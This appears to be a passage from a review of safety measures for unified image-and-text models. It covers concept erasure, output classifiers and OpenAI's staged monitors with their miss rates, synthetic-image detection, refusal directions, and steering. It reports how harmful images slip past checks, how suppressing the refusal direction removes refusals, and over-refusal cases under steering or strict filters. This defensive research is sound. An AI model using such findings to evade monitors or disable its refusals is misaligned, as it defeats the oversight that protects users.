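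In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 56 objects and taught BAGEL either to draw each object or to name it from pictures, but not both. After learning to draw an object, BAGEL picked its name from four options 52% of the time, up from 24% before training. But when tested on some of the objects without options, it was no better at supplying the name than before. After learning to name objects from pictures, it drew the right one 36% of the time, up from 4%. Knowledge therefore transfers between the two abilities, but incompletely. Removing a concept from drawing might similarly weaken recognition without ending it, though removing a concept may not work the same way as adding one.

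Research on models that read images but only write text also finds that forgetting is uneven. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that forgetting carried over less from text-only training to questions about images than from training on both text and images to text-only questions. Models that failed a direct question could sometimes still answer a reworded one. According to Chew, Lu and colleagues in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), many tests can't distinguish between a model that has forgotten a concept and one that has forgotten only the examples it trained on. Testing whether a concept has been erased from a unified model would therefore need new pictures and indirect questions, as well as a request to draw the concept.

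BAGEL generates images with a separate set of weights, so a developer could erase a concept from those weights without affecting the model's ability to recognize or describe it. Wang and colleagues found that training only the image weights left BAGEL's understanding unchanged, as the design guarantees. But the image weights still draw on the text side through attention at every layer, so they would have to learn to ignore a concept that the rest of the model still represents.

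## Classifiers that check the finished image

An output classifier checks only the finished picture. It needs no token probabilities, noise predictions or hidden states, so a developer can attach the same one to Liquid, BAGEL or Stable Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion and concept erasure both needed rework for image tokens, but the classifier receives Liquid's pictures as ordinary pixels. How the user asked also matters less. If four innocuous edits turn a kitchen scene into a knife attack, checks on the individual requests may miss it, but the attack is visible in the last picture.

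Because output classifiers check the finished image, they are the easiest technique to carry over from diffusion models. They could still fail if images from unified models look unlike their training data, or if the harm is not visible in the image.

### The stages of a deployed system

Commercial products combine checks on the finished image with earlier checks. OpenAI's addendum of March 2025 describes three stages. The chat model can refuse to call the image generator. If it calls the generator, text and image classifiers check the prompt. After generation, a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" checks the image, alongside classifiers for child sexual abuse material. The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies.

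| Stage | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model's refusal | The conversation so far | The picture that would result |
| Check on the request | The prompt for the image generator and any uploaded pictures | How the generator will interpret them |
| Check on the finished image | The picture | The words that will later surround it |

Later versions keep this layout but strengthen the checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers screen each request before the image model receives it, and the reasoning monitor checks both the input and the output. In Images 2.5, a language model screens the requests, and OpenAI added a check that analyzes prompts and uploaded pictures together. This should help with instructions that are harmless on their own but harmful when applied to a particular photograph.

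The monitor also enforces a policy on biological risks. A bioweapons expert had found that a few images from Images 2.0, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and reports that it performs comparably to its text monitors, but gives no figures.

Google has published less about its filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists the kinds of content Google tries to prevent and names "safety filtering" as one of its mitigations, but gives no error rates. For more detail on safety, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, whose automated safety tests cover written answers. Google has since released a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to October 2026.

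### How much each stage catches

To measure the checks on Images 2.0 separately, OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts and had a grader model judge each image ten times. If the consensus was that an image broke policy, OpenAI recorded whether the request check, the image check or both would have caught it. It tested both the standard mode and the thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures.

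| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

The image check caught more than the request check in both modes, but neither was enough alone. The two complement each other because they mostly make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 20 images would get past both checks in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, which is close to the actual numbers.

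Images made in thinking mode broke policy much less often, but the checks caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, probably because thinking mode avoids the blatant cases, which are the easiest to detect. As a result, the proportion of all images that were both harmful and undetected was nearly the same, at 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. Adding steering or erasure to a model could have the same effect, so a filter's old catch rate may no longer apply.

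These rates may also be too favourable, because the grader and the monitor are both OpenAI models, and a harmful image that the grader misses counts as safe.

### Refusals by the system and by the model

Outsiders can't measure the stages of a commercial product separately, but they can record how it refuses. In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal. In a system-level refusal, the product blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model itself writes that it won't help.

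GPT-5 refused far more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task. On tasks that called for text, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, while most of Gemini's were system-level. On tasks that called for an image, both products gave only system-level refusals, which Lee and colleagues suggest may be due to additional filters around image generation.

It is a little surprising that GPT-5 gave no written refusals, because OpenAI describes the chat model as the first stage of its defences. The researchers' requests may have reached the image generator without a chat model deciding whether to call it. These refusals aren't evidence that either image model has learned to decline, because filters alone could have produced all of them. An error message also doesn't show whether the request or the finished picture triggered the block.

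### Whether harm classifiers work on images from unified models

Leng and colleagues provide an indirect test of whether a harm classifier transfers. They generated images with diffusion and unified models, filtered them with NSFW-detector, and then used OpenAI's Moderation API to count the unsafe images that got through. The table shows results for their 30 long prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

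| Model | Unsafe images without the filter | Unsafe images after filtering | Share of unsafe images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.0% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 20.0% | 15.0% | 25% |
| Janus-Pro | 61.3% | 44.3% | 28% |
| TokenFlow | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0% |

The filter removed about the same share of unsafe images from Janus-Pro as from the two diffusion models, so images made from tokens don't seem particularly hard for it to detect. It removed nothing from TokenFlow, but Leng and colleagues mention that TokenFlow can't draw sexually explicit images, so a filter that mainly recognises nudity would have little to find. The filter performed poorly on every model, and Janus-Pro ended up with the most unsafe images because it started with the most.

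This test depends on the Moderation API, which is itself a classifier. If the API misses certain harmful images from unified models, the table leaves them out. The API's 89.2% agreement with human labels comes from a mixed sample of 400 images, and Leng and colleagues did not report separate figures for unified and diffusion models. A better test would have people label images from each type of model and compare how many harmful ones the classifier misses.

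Some openly available classifiers did much worse on the same sample. The Safety Checker that comes with Stable Diffusion turns an image into a vector and blocks the image if that vector is too close to any of a stored set of vectors representing sexual concepts. It agreed with the human labels on only 59.0% of the 400 images, making about 164 errors. Its narrow scope is probably part of the reason, since the study also counted violent, hateful, disturbing and political images as unsafe. A classifier from the 2023 study *Unsafe Diffusion* covers all five categories and agreed with the labels 73.5% of the time, making about 106 errors.

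Agreement rates do not distinguish missed harmful images from false alarms. But the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier flagged more images than the Moderation API did for all four models in the table. If the API is more accurate, a large share of the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier's errors must be false alarms.

Developers now have better open options, because they can give a general vision-language model a written policy and ask it to judge the picture. One example is Qwen3-VL-8B, which Uni-SafeBench used as its judge. It was somewhat lenient but agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, which is some evidence that such a judge can handle the output of unified models.

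### Detecting that an image is synthetic

Recognising that an image is harmful is a different task from recognising that an AI model made it, because a synthetic picture of a beach can be harmless and a real photograph can be illegal. Recognising AI images matters when the harm lies in deception, as with a fake photograph of a politician meeting a criminal.

Pictures from unified models can be harder for some detectors to recognise as fake. Leng and colleagues gave seven models 2,000 harmless captions and measured the share of the resulting pictures that each of four detectors, two commercial and two open, recognised as fake. On one set of captions, the open detector AIorNot-SigLIP2 recognised more than 81% of the pictures from each diffusion model, but only 60.0% from the unified model VILA-U and 47.8% from Janus, another unified model. The other open detector, DE-FAKE, was more reliable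 on both types of model, though it scored slightly lower on the unified ones.

Retraining can close most of this gap. When Leng and colleagues trained DE-FAKE from scratch on 42,000 pictures, half real and half generated by the seven models, it was more than 90% accurate on pictures from every model. When all the fake pictures in the training set came from Janus, the detector was almost perfect on Janus pictures but did poorly on those from other models, including other unified ones. A detector may therefore need new training data whenever a new generator comes out.

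Longer prompts also made the unified models' pictures harder to detect, even for the detector trained on all seven models. As the prompts became more detailed, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow and from 98.2% to 87.7% on VILA-U, but stayed at about 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Leng and colleagues think the unified models used the extra detail to draw more realistic scenes.

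Detectors of synthetic images probably transfer to new generators less well than harm classifiers do, because they rely on faint traces that differ between generators. Harm classifiers detect content, such as a weapon or a naked body, that must be recognisable for the image to serve its purpose.

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by marking images when the system generates them. In Images 2.5, OpenAI attaches a record of the picture's origin to the file, using the C2PA standard, and adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Neither shows whether a picture is harmful, and an unmarked picture may still come from another model.

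### Harm in the combination of picture and text

Some harm comes only from the combination of a picture and its text. In a guide to wild mushrooms, a picture of a death cap labelled "safe to eat" could kill someone, but the same picture is useful with the label "deadly poisonous", and "safe to eat" is fine next to a chanterelle. An image check must either allow the death cap with both labels or block it with both, and a text check has the same problem with "safe to eat". Running both checks does not help, because the picture and the label are each acceptable in some other guide.

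*UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of harm, made up of 495 requests for text and a picture together. A language model selected requests where a picture would add to the harm, for example by clarifying a dangerous procedure or providing false evidence for a story. The pictures for the 92 disinformation requests include forged documents and staged surveillance footage.

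GPT-4o-mini scored each text and picture together. Refusals got 0, and other outputs got up to 10 based on their potential for real-world harm, how easily someone could act on them, and how much the picture added. A score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. The table gives baseline results, without the attack method that the researchers also developed.

| Model | ASR, all requests | ASR, disinformation | ASR, hate speech | Average severity (0–10) |
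|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 47.8% | 13.8% | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 40.2% | 8.3% | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 40.2% | 11.0% | 1.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 60.9% | 5.5% | 2.34 |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 3.43 |

Disinformation succeeded much more often than hate speech on every model. A hateful message is often obvious from the words or the picture alone, while a forged medical record looks like a real one. Refusals can't fully explain the gap, because BAGEL, which rarely refuses on other benchmarks, also scored low on hate speech. The judge may have given hateful output lower scores because it contains fewer instructions that someone could follow.

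The benchmark shows that these systems produce harmful combinations of text and images, but it doesn't measure how much of the harm comes from the combination. The judge would also have to score the text and the image separately to measure that. Luo and colleagues also did not test an image-only filter on the outputs, so the share of harmful outputs it would miss is unknown.

A classifier that checks text and images together would need the user's request, the complete reply and all its pictures, in order. Its training data should include the same picture with acceptable and unacceptable text, because otherwise the classifier could score well just by learning which pictures look risky. When a model alternates between text and images, a later sentence can change what an earlier picture means, so the system would have to hold back the picture until the text is finished or check it again afterwards.

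For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyzes the prompt and uploaded pictures together. It describes the final check as examining the output image, and does not mention checking that image together with the text of the chat model's reply. Even a good joint check of the image and reply would not help if a user downloaded a harmless picture and later added a false caption.

### The model as its own judge

A unified model can also read images, so a developer could ask it to check its own pictures instead of running a separate classifier. Codebook editing already relies on this ability to find harmful examples. Lee and colleagues measure it with the Self-Awareness Score (SAS), the share of outputs on which the model and an external judge agree:

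$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R(y_j) = S(y_j)]$$

R is the external judge's verdict on output y_j, and S is the model's own verdict. Each is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The term in the sum is 1 when the verdicts match and 0 otherwise.

Most of the stronger models scored around 60% and had high average risk ratings. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating but also a low SAS, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between producing safe output and recognising unsafe output.

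An SAS of 60% is weak. About 54% of BAGEL's outputs in UniSAFE were harmful, averaged over its tasks, so the model could get an SAS of roughly 54% by calling everything unsafe. The score also counts missed harm and false alarms equally. Suppose that 50 out of 100 outputs are harmful. One model catches all 50 but also flags 40 harmless ones, while another catches only 10 and flags nothing else. Both have an SAS of 60%, but a filter built on the first would block most harmless outputs, while one built on the second would let most harmful outputs through.

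This also makes GPT-5's result hard to interpret. The external judges found about 21% of its outputs harmful, averaged over the seven tasks, so if GPT-5 had called every output safe, its SAS would have been about 79%. A score well below that would mean that GPT-5 often called outputs unsafe when the judges accepted them. That would not by itself show that GPT-5 is bad at recognising harm, because it may have applied a stricter standard than the judges, or reacted to the harmful request even when its own answer was a refusal.

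Lee and colleagues found cases in which a model recognised a harmful request but still produced unsafe output. Having the model check its output in a separate step could prevent some of these failures. This would help less when the model doesn't understand why a picture is harmful, because the same gap in knowledge would affect both the drawing and the check. A separate classifier is less likely to have exactly the same gaps.

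### False positives, delay and cost

Because most image requests are harmless, even an accurate filter can block more acceptable pictures than harmful ones. Suppose one picture in 1,000 breaks policy, and a check catches 87% of those but also blocks 1% of acceptable pictures. Out of a million pictures, it would block about 870 harmful and 9,990 acceptable ones, so 92% of the blocked pictures would be acceptable. When OpenAI announced Images 2.6 in November 2026, it gave a volume of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 4 million acceptable pictures a week.

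Unlike OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, the 2025 addendum reports how many acceptable requests the system blocks. On difficult test conversations that OpenAI generated automatically, the prompt and image filters let through unsafe output 3.1% of the time and wrongly refused 10.1% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe output to 2.5% but increased wrongful refusals to 17.0%.

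Sometimes a developer chooses to accept many false positives. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, and it tuned a classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic images of children, but only 80% of the images it gave that label were correct. By those figures, it missed about 33 of these images and wrongly labelled about 270 others.

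Overly strict filters can also make a product useless for legitimate work. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the image filter blocks entire categories of clothing and forces businesses back to expensive photo shoots. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but swimwear and underwear are obviously hard for a nudity filter to handle.

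The image check also makes the user wait, because it can't finish until the picture is complete. A small classifier should add little delay, but a reasoning model takes longer. In the Images 2.0 test, OpenAI's production monitor missed 12.7% of the standard-mode violations that the grader identified, but the grader used high reasoning effort and judged each image ten times, which would be expensive to do for every picture.

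Checking requests first saves some of the computation used to generate images. In the same test, the request check could have stopped 77.2% of the harmful images in standard mode before the model generated them. With BAGEL, a developer could also check the rough picture partway through and stop early. That would work less well with Liquid, which generates images from the top down.

### Models whose users can remove the check

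An output classifier is separate from the model, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out, as Leng and colleagues did in their main tests. A user can skip a self-check just as easily, even though it needs no second model.

For open models, an image classifier works only where someone other than the user controls the software. A company that hosts BAGEL can screen every picture before returning it, and a social network can screen uploads without knowing which model produced them. Neither can stop a person from generating a harmful picture on their own computer and sharing it privately.

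## What a refusal direction is, and whether it works when the harm is in an input image

Guidance, concept erasure and image classifiers come from work on image generators, but a unified model may also keep a safeguard from the language model it was built on, the learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can represent much of this tendency as a vector in the model's hidden states, called the refusal direction. If harmful pictures activate this direction as harmful words do, a developer could strengthen it without collecting harmful images. Tests on vision-language models, which read images but write only text, show that harmful pictures do activate it, although harmless pictures can too.

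### How researchers compute the direction

The usual method is a difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden state h at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{harm}|}\sum_{x \in D_{harm}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{safe}|}\sum_{x \in D_{safe}} h(x)$$

Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual requests, such as topic or length, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common. If r is scaled to length 1, its dot product with a new hidden state measures how far that state lies along the refusal direction.

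Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the hidden states at the formatting tokens that follow the user's request. Each combination of layer and token position gave a candidate vector, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. Adding this vector to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

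### What later work changed

A single vector can control refusal without being the whole mechanism. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that each control refusal. They also found cones in which every vector controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected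 how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context.

Written reasoning complicates steering further. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that reasons in text before it answers. Steering changed the model's decision far less often when its original reasoning was kept than when it reasoned again under steering, so the refusal depended partly on the written reasoning. The paper tested only one model, but the result could matter for BAGEL, which can reason about a prompt before drawing.

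The refusal direction also differs from a representation of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at two positions in the prompt. The states at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

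To test whether the difference affects behaviour, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A commenter on the researchers' forum post objected that "No" is not a true refusal, because a model that refuses would decline to answer at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the vector may simply bring out the tokens a model has learned to refuse with.

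Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also found distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two nearly coincide in the middle layers and are almost perpendicular in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the direction that detects harm and the change that accompanies a refusal have a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Chua and colleagues also found that a model can fail to register harm in the prompt but register it in its own answer while writing it. When they trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, the average success rate of jailbreak attacks fell by more than three-quarters.

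The refusal direction seems to come mostly from safety training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart before post-training, although the model already represented moral content by then. OLMo-3's refusals responded to a narrow cue of harm rather than wider moral judgement, while Llama's drew on broader moral content.

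The refusal direction may therefore be weak or missing in unified models. Janus-Pro started from a base model without safety training, and BAGEL lost most of its original language model's refusals.

### Applying a text direction to harmful images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone also works on images. They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions, and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it accepted. The refusal direction was the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They then asked each model to caption safe and harmful pictures while amplifying the part of its hidden state that already lay along that direction.

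In most layers, this raised refusal more for harmful pictures than for safe ones, so the text direction carries over to images. But it also made the models refuse many safe pictures. At one layer of Gemma3, the model refused 96.4% of them. The hidden states for both kinds of picture lay far along the refusal direction, apparently because of something that all image inputs share.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose that hidden states average (3, 1) for harmful text and (1, 1) for harmless text. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to the unit vector r = (1, 0), so a state's refusal score is its first coordinate. Harmful text scores 3 on average and harmless text scores 1. Suppose a photograph of a beach has the hidden state (2.8, 4). Its second coordinate is large because it is an image, which doesn't affect the refusal score. The harmless photograph still scores 2.8, almost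 the same as harmful text.

To estimate what images have in common, D'Incà and colleagues fed each model randomly coloured images with no content. If their average is (2.6, 4), subtracting it from the beach photograph leaves (0.2, 0), which scores 0.2. After the same subtraction, a harmful picture at (4.1, 4) would score 1.5.

Subtraction lowers every image's score by 2.6, so the images keep the same ranking. It does change which images score above zero, and this matters because the full method, MARS, steers only inputs whose corrected score is above zero. A developer with labelled pictures could have chosen a threshold directly, but the coloured images provide one without labels. Eight coloured images worked about as well as 128.

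The table shows the percentage of safe and harmful pictures that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Safe, no steering | Harmful, no steering | Safe, MARS without correction | Harmful, MARS without correction | Safe, full MARS | Harmful, full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 0.1 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
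| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused nearly everything. With it, the model refused 68.1% of the harmful pictures and 7.3% of the safe ones. But the correction also reduced refusals of harmful pictures in other models. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on these pictures fell from 97.9% to 78.5%, and Qwen3.5's fell by about 15 percentage points.

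Some of the remaining refusals of safe pictures may come from how MARS sets the strength of its push toward refusal. The push equals the hidden state's distance to the nearer of the two text averages. In the example, these averages lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) if they are centred on their midpoint. The beach photograph at (0.2, 0) is 0.8 from the refusal average, so MARS would push it by 0.8, but it would push the harmful picture at (1.5, 0) by only 0.5. Any score above zero triggers the full push, so a threshold slightly above zero might spare more harmless pictures.

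MARS also raised refusal rates when a harmful picture came with a harmless instruction. On HADES, a set of such pictures that also contain written cues, InternVL 3.5's refusal rate rose from 16.7% to 88.3%. On harmful videos, Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

Accuracy on the image-reasoning test MMMU hardly changed for four of the five models. Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, although it had refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures in the captioning test. A model that rarely refuses ordinary photographs may therefore still fail to answer questions about diagrams and charts.

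The refusal rates count only set phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they miss refusals worded differently. *Beyond a Single Direction* checked this kind of phrase matching by hand on its reasoning model and found that it caught only 36% of refusals. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse to caption a violent picture at all, since a moderator or a blind user may need the description.

In a different task, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered vision-language models to refuse questions outside a chosen set of school subjects (*Steering to Say No*). Steering without a gate caused over-refusal, raising refusals of permitted questions from 0% to 97%. With a gate, the rate was 0.5%. The researchers also warn that steering text tokens can overwhelm the visual evidence, which would matter when only the picture shows that a request is harmful.

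### Images can make a model stricter or more lenient

Earlier research found that images push models away from refusal. According to *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), attaching even a blank image to a harmful request shifted hidden states toward those associated with safe requests. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the same kind of shift along the refusal direction and uses it to explain why jailbreaks with images succeed.

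These findings don't directly contradict those of D'Incà and colleagues, who measured where image inputs lie, not how an added image moves a fixed text request. But the effect of adding an image also varies between models. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), an image unrelated to the request made four commercially hosted models stricter but lowered refusal by 33 percentage points in the open model pixtral-12b. Another open model, qwen3-vl-8b, was served the same way as pixtral-12b but refused more often with the image. A developer would therefore have to measure the neutral average separately for each model.

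### Whether the picture or the question decides

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the image from that of the accompanying text. They combined 472 harmful intentions with three kinds of question and eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful image and a picture of harmful text. They tested ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to classify whether each answer was a refusal.

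The table gives refusal rates in percent. The unrelated question is a harmless request that has nothing to do with the picture. The neutral question says the picture shows an activity and asks the model to "list steps in detail to perform this activity".

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful image | Unrelated question, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful image | Neutral question, picture of harmful text |
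|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
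| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. When the question was harmful, most models refused about as often with a harmful picture as with none. When a harmful picture came with a harmless, unrelated question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

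Those low rates aren't necessarily a failure. If a user attaches a picture of a bomb and asks for the capital of France, answering does no harm, and Li and colleagues count refusals in this condition as over-refusal. The neutral question is a better test of whether models respond to harm in a picture, because answering it would mean explaining how to do what the picture shows. Refusal rates for that question ranged from 10.4% to 93.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 25.4% of the time when the picture was irrelevant and 89.2% when the question was about it. The text strongly affects refusal, partly by determining whether the picture is relevant to the request.

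All ten models refused the neutral question more often when the harmful content appeared as written words in the picture. This fits the idea that their safety training works best on language. Another possible reason is that written words state an intention outright, while a photograph of a knife can have many innocent explanations.

A refusal also doesn't prove that a model recognised the harm. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models harmless questions about pictures that lacked the information needed to answer them. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests still raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 10 to 13 percentage points.

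Li and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that drive refusal, using the same statistical criteria for text and images. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model for text, less than 0.01% of the total, and zero to nine for images. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusals of the neutral question with a harmful picture by about 20 percentage points on average, while disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect. So the text mechanism accounts for part of the models' response to harmful pictures, which helps explain why a direction computed from text works on images. Most refusals remained, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

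The further claim that text safety takes up about five directions in the hidden states, while visual safety needs at least 50, is less well supported. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 percentage points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. The effect may have levelled off because the directions missed most of the mechanism, not because five captured it. For images, removing the first direction alone lowered refusal by 30 points, more than half of the 53-point maximum reached at 50 directions. Visual refusal may therefore involve many directions, with one mattering much more than the rest.

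The study was also narrow. Li and colleagues chose the 472 intentions because models consistently refused them as text, and one dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the neuron search. They intervened only in the language model, not in the encoder that processes the pictures.

### Why refusal in words leaves image generation open

All the models in these experiments answer in text, and the researchers counted written refusals. Li and colleagues also identified safety neurons by their effect on the probability that an answer starts with a refusal. MARS steers at the first generated token, where "I'm sorry" could begin. When the interface forces a unified model to generate an image, that token is part of the image, so even a strongly active refusal direction may not produce a refusal. These experiments don't test whether steering image tokens would change the image.

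A vision-language model receives the complete picture, including any harmful content, before it answers. When a unified model draws from a text prompt, it starts with only the text, so the refusal direction should work on the prompt as it does in a language model, without any correction for images. The correction would matter when a user uploads a picture for editing, and perhaps later in generation, once part of the new picture has become input for the rest.

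Four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested learned text and images together from the start, and they showed the same imbalance between text and image neurons. This suggests that joint training alone doesn't give a model as clear a mechanism for refusing harmful images as for refusing harmful text. But none of the four generates images, and training a model to generate them may change the refusal direction. A developer would have to recompute the direction for the finished unified model, which may refuse too few requests to provide good examples of refusal. Still, MARS raised refusals of harmful images by 28 percentage points in LLaVA 1.5, an older vision-language model that refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions.

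## Whether steering vectors found in text change generated images

A steering vector computed from text can change the images a unified model generates, at least for general attributes such as mood, age and colour. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues computed vectors from pairs of sentences and added them to image tokens while a model was generating an image. MARS applied a text direction to input images instead. Gan, Fu and colleagues, in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that vectors from text-only language models improved image understanding in related models.

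The tests covered only harmless attributes, so the results don't show that a vector can keep harmful content out of a picture. Other researchers have found that text and images are poorly connected inside unified models, and that editing a fact in a model's text rarely changes its pictures.

### How the experiment worked

Zeng and colleagues chose three models that generate text and images with the same weights, so that they could add the same vector to either kind of token: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, so they carry some of an image's meaning. The image tokens of Emu3.5 and Liquid come from tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels.

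Each of the eight concepts has two opposite poles. Four describe people or scenes: sad or happy, young or old, clean or dirty, and peaceful or chaotic. The others are visual: small or large, far or near, left or right, and blue or red.

For each concept, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images. The sentences in a pair differ only in the attribute at the end, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For each image pair, an AI model drew a picture and an editing model changed it once toward each attribute, with instructions to keep everything else the same.

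As with the refusal direction, the steering vector at each layer is the average difference between the hidden states of the two poles. The researchers used the hidden state of the last token for a sentence and the average over all the image tokens for an image. They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to the hidden state of every token the model generated. The sign of α determines which pole the vector pushes toward. In the main experiments, they steered four neighbouring layers at a time, early, in the middle or late in the network. They steered eight at a time in Emu3.5, which has about twice as many layers.

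While the model generated an image, steering was applied only to the image tokens, not to the prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether image tokens respond to a direction found in text, but not whether changing how the model processes the prompt would change the image.

### What recovery measures

For each concept, the models generated text and images from 20 neutral prompts, with and without steering. A judge model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was given the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and asked to pick which showed more of one pole, such as happiness. A correct choice scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0. The concept rate is the average score over the 20 prompts.

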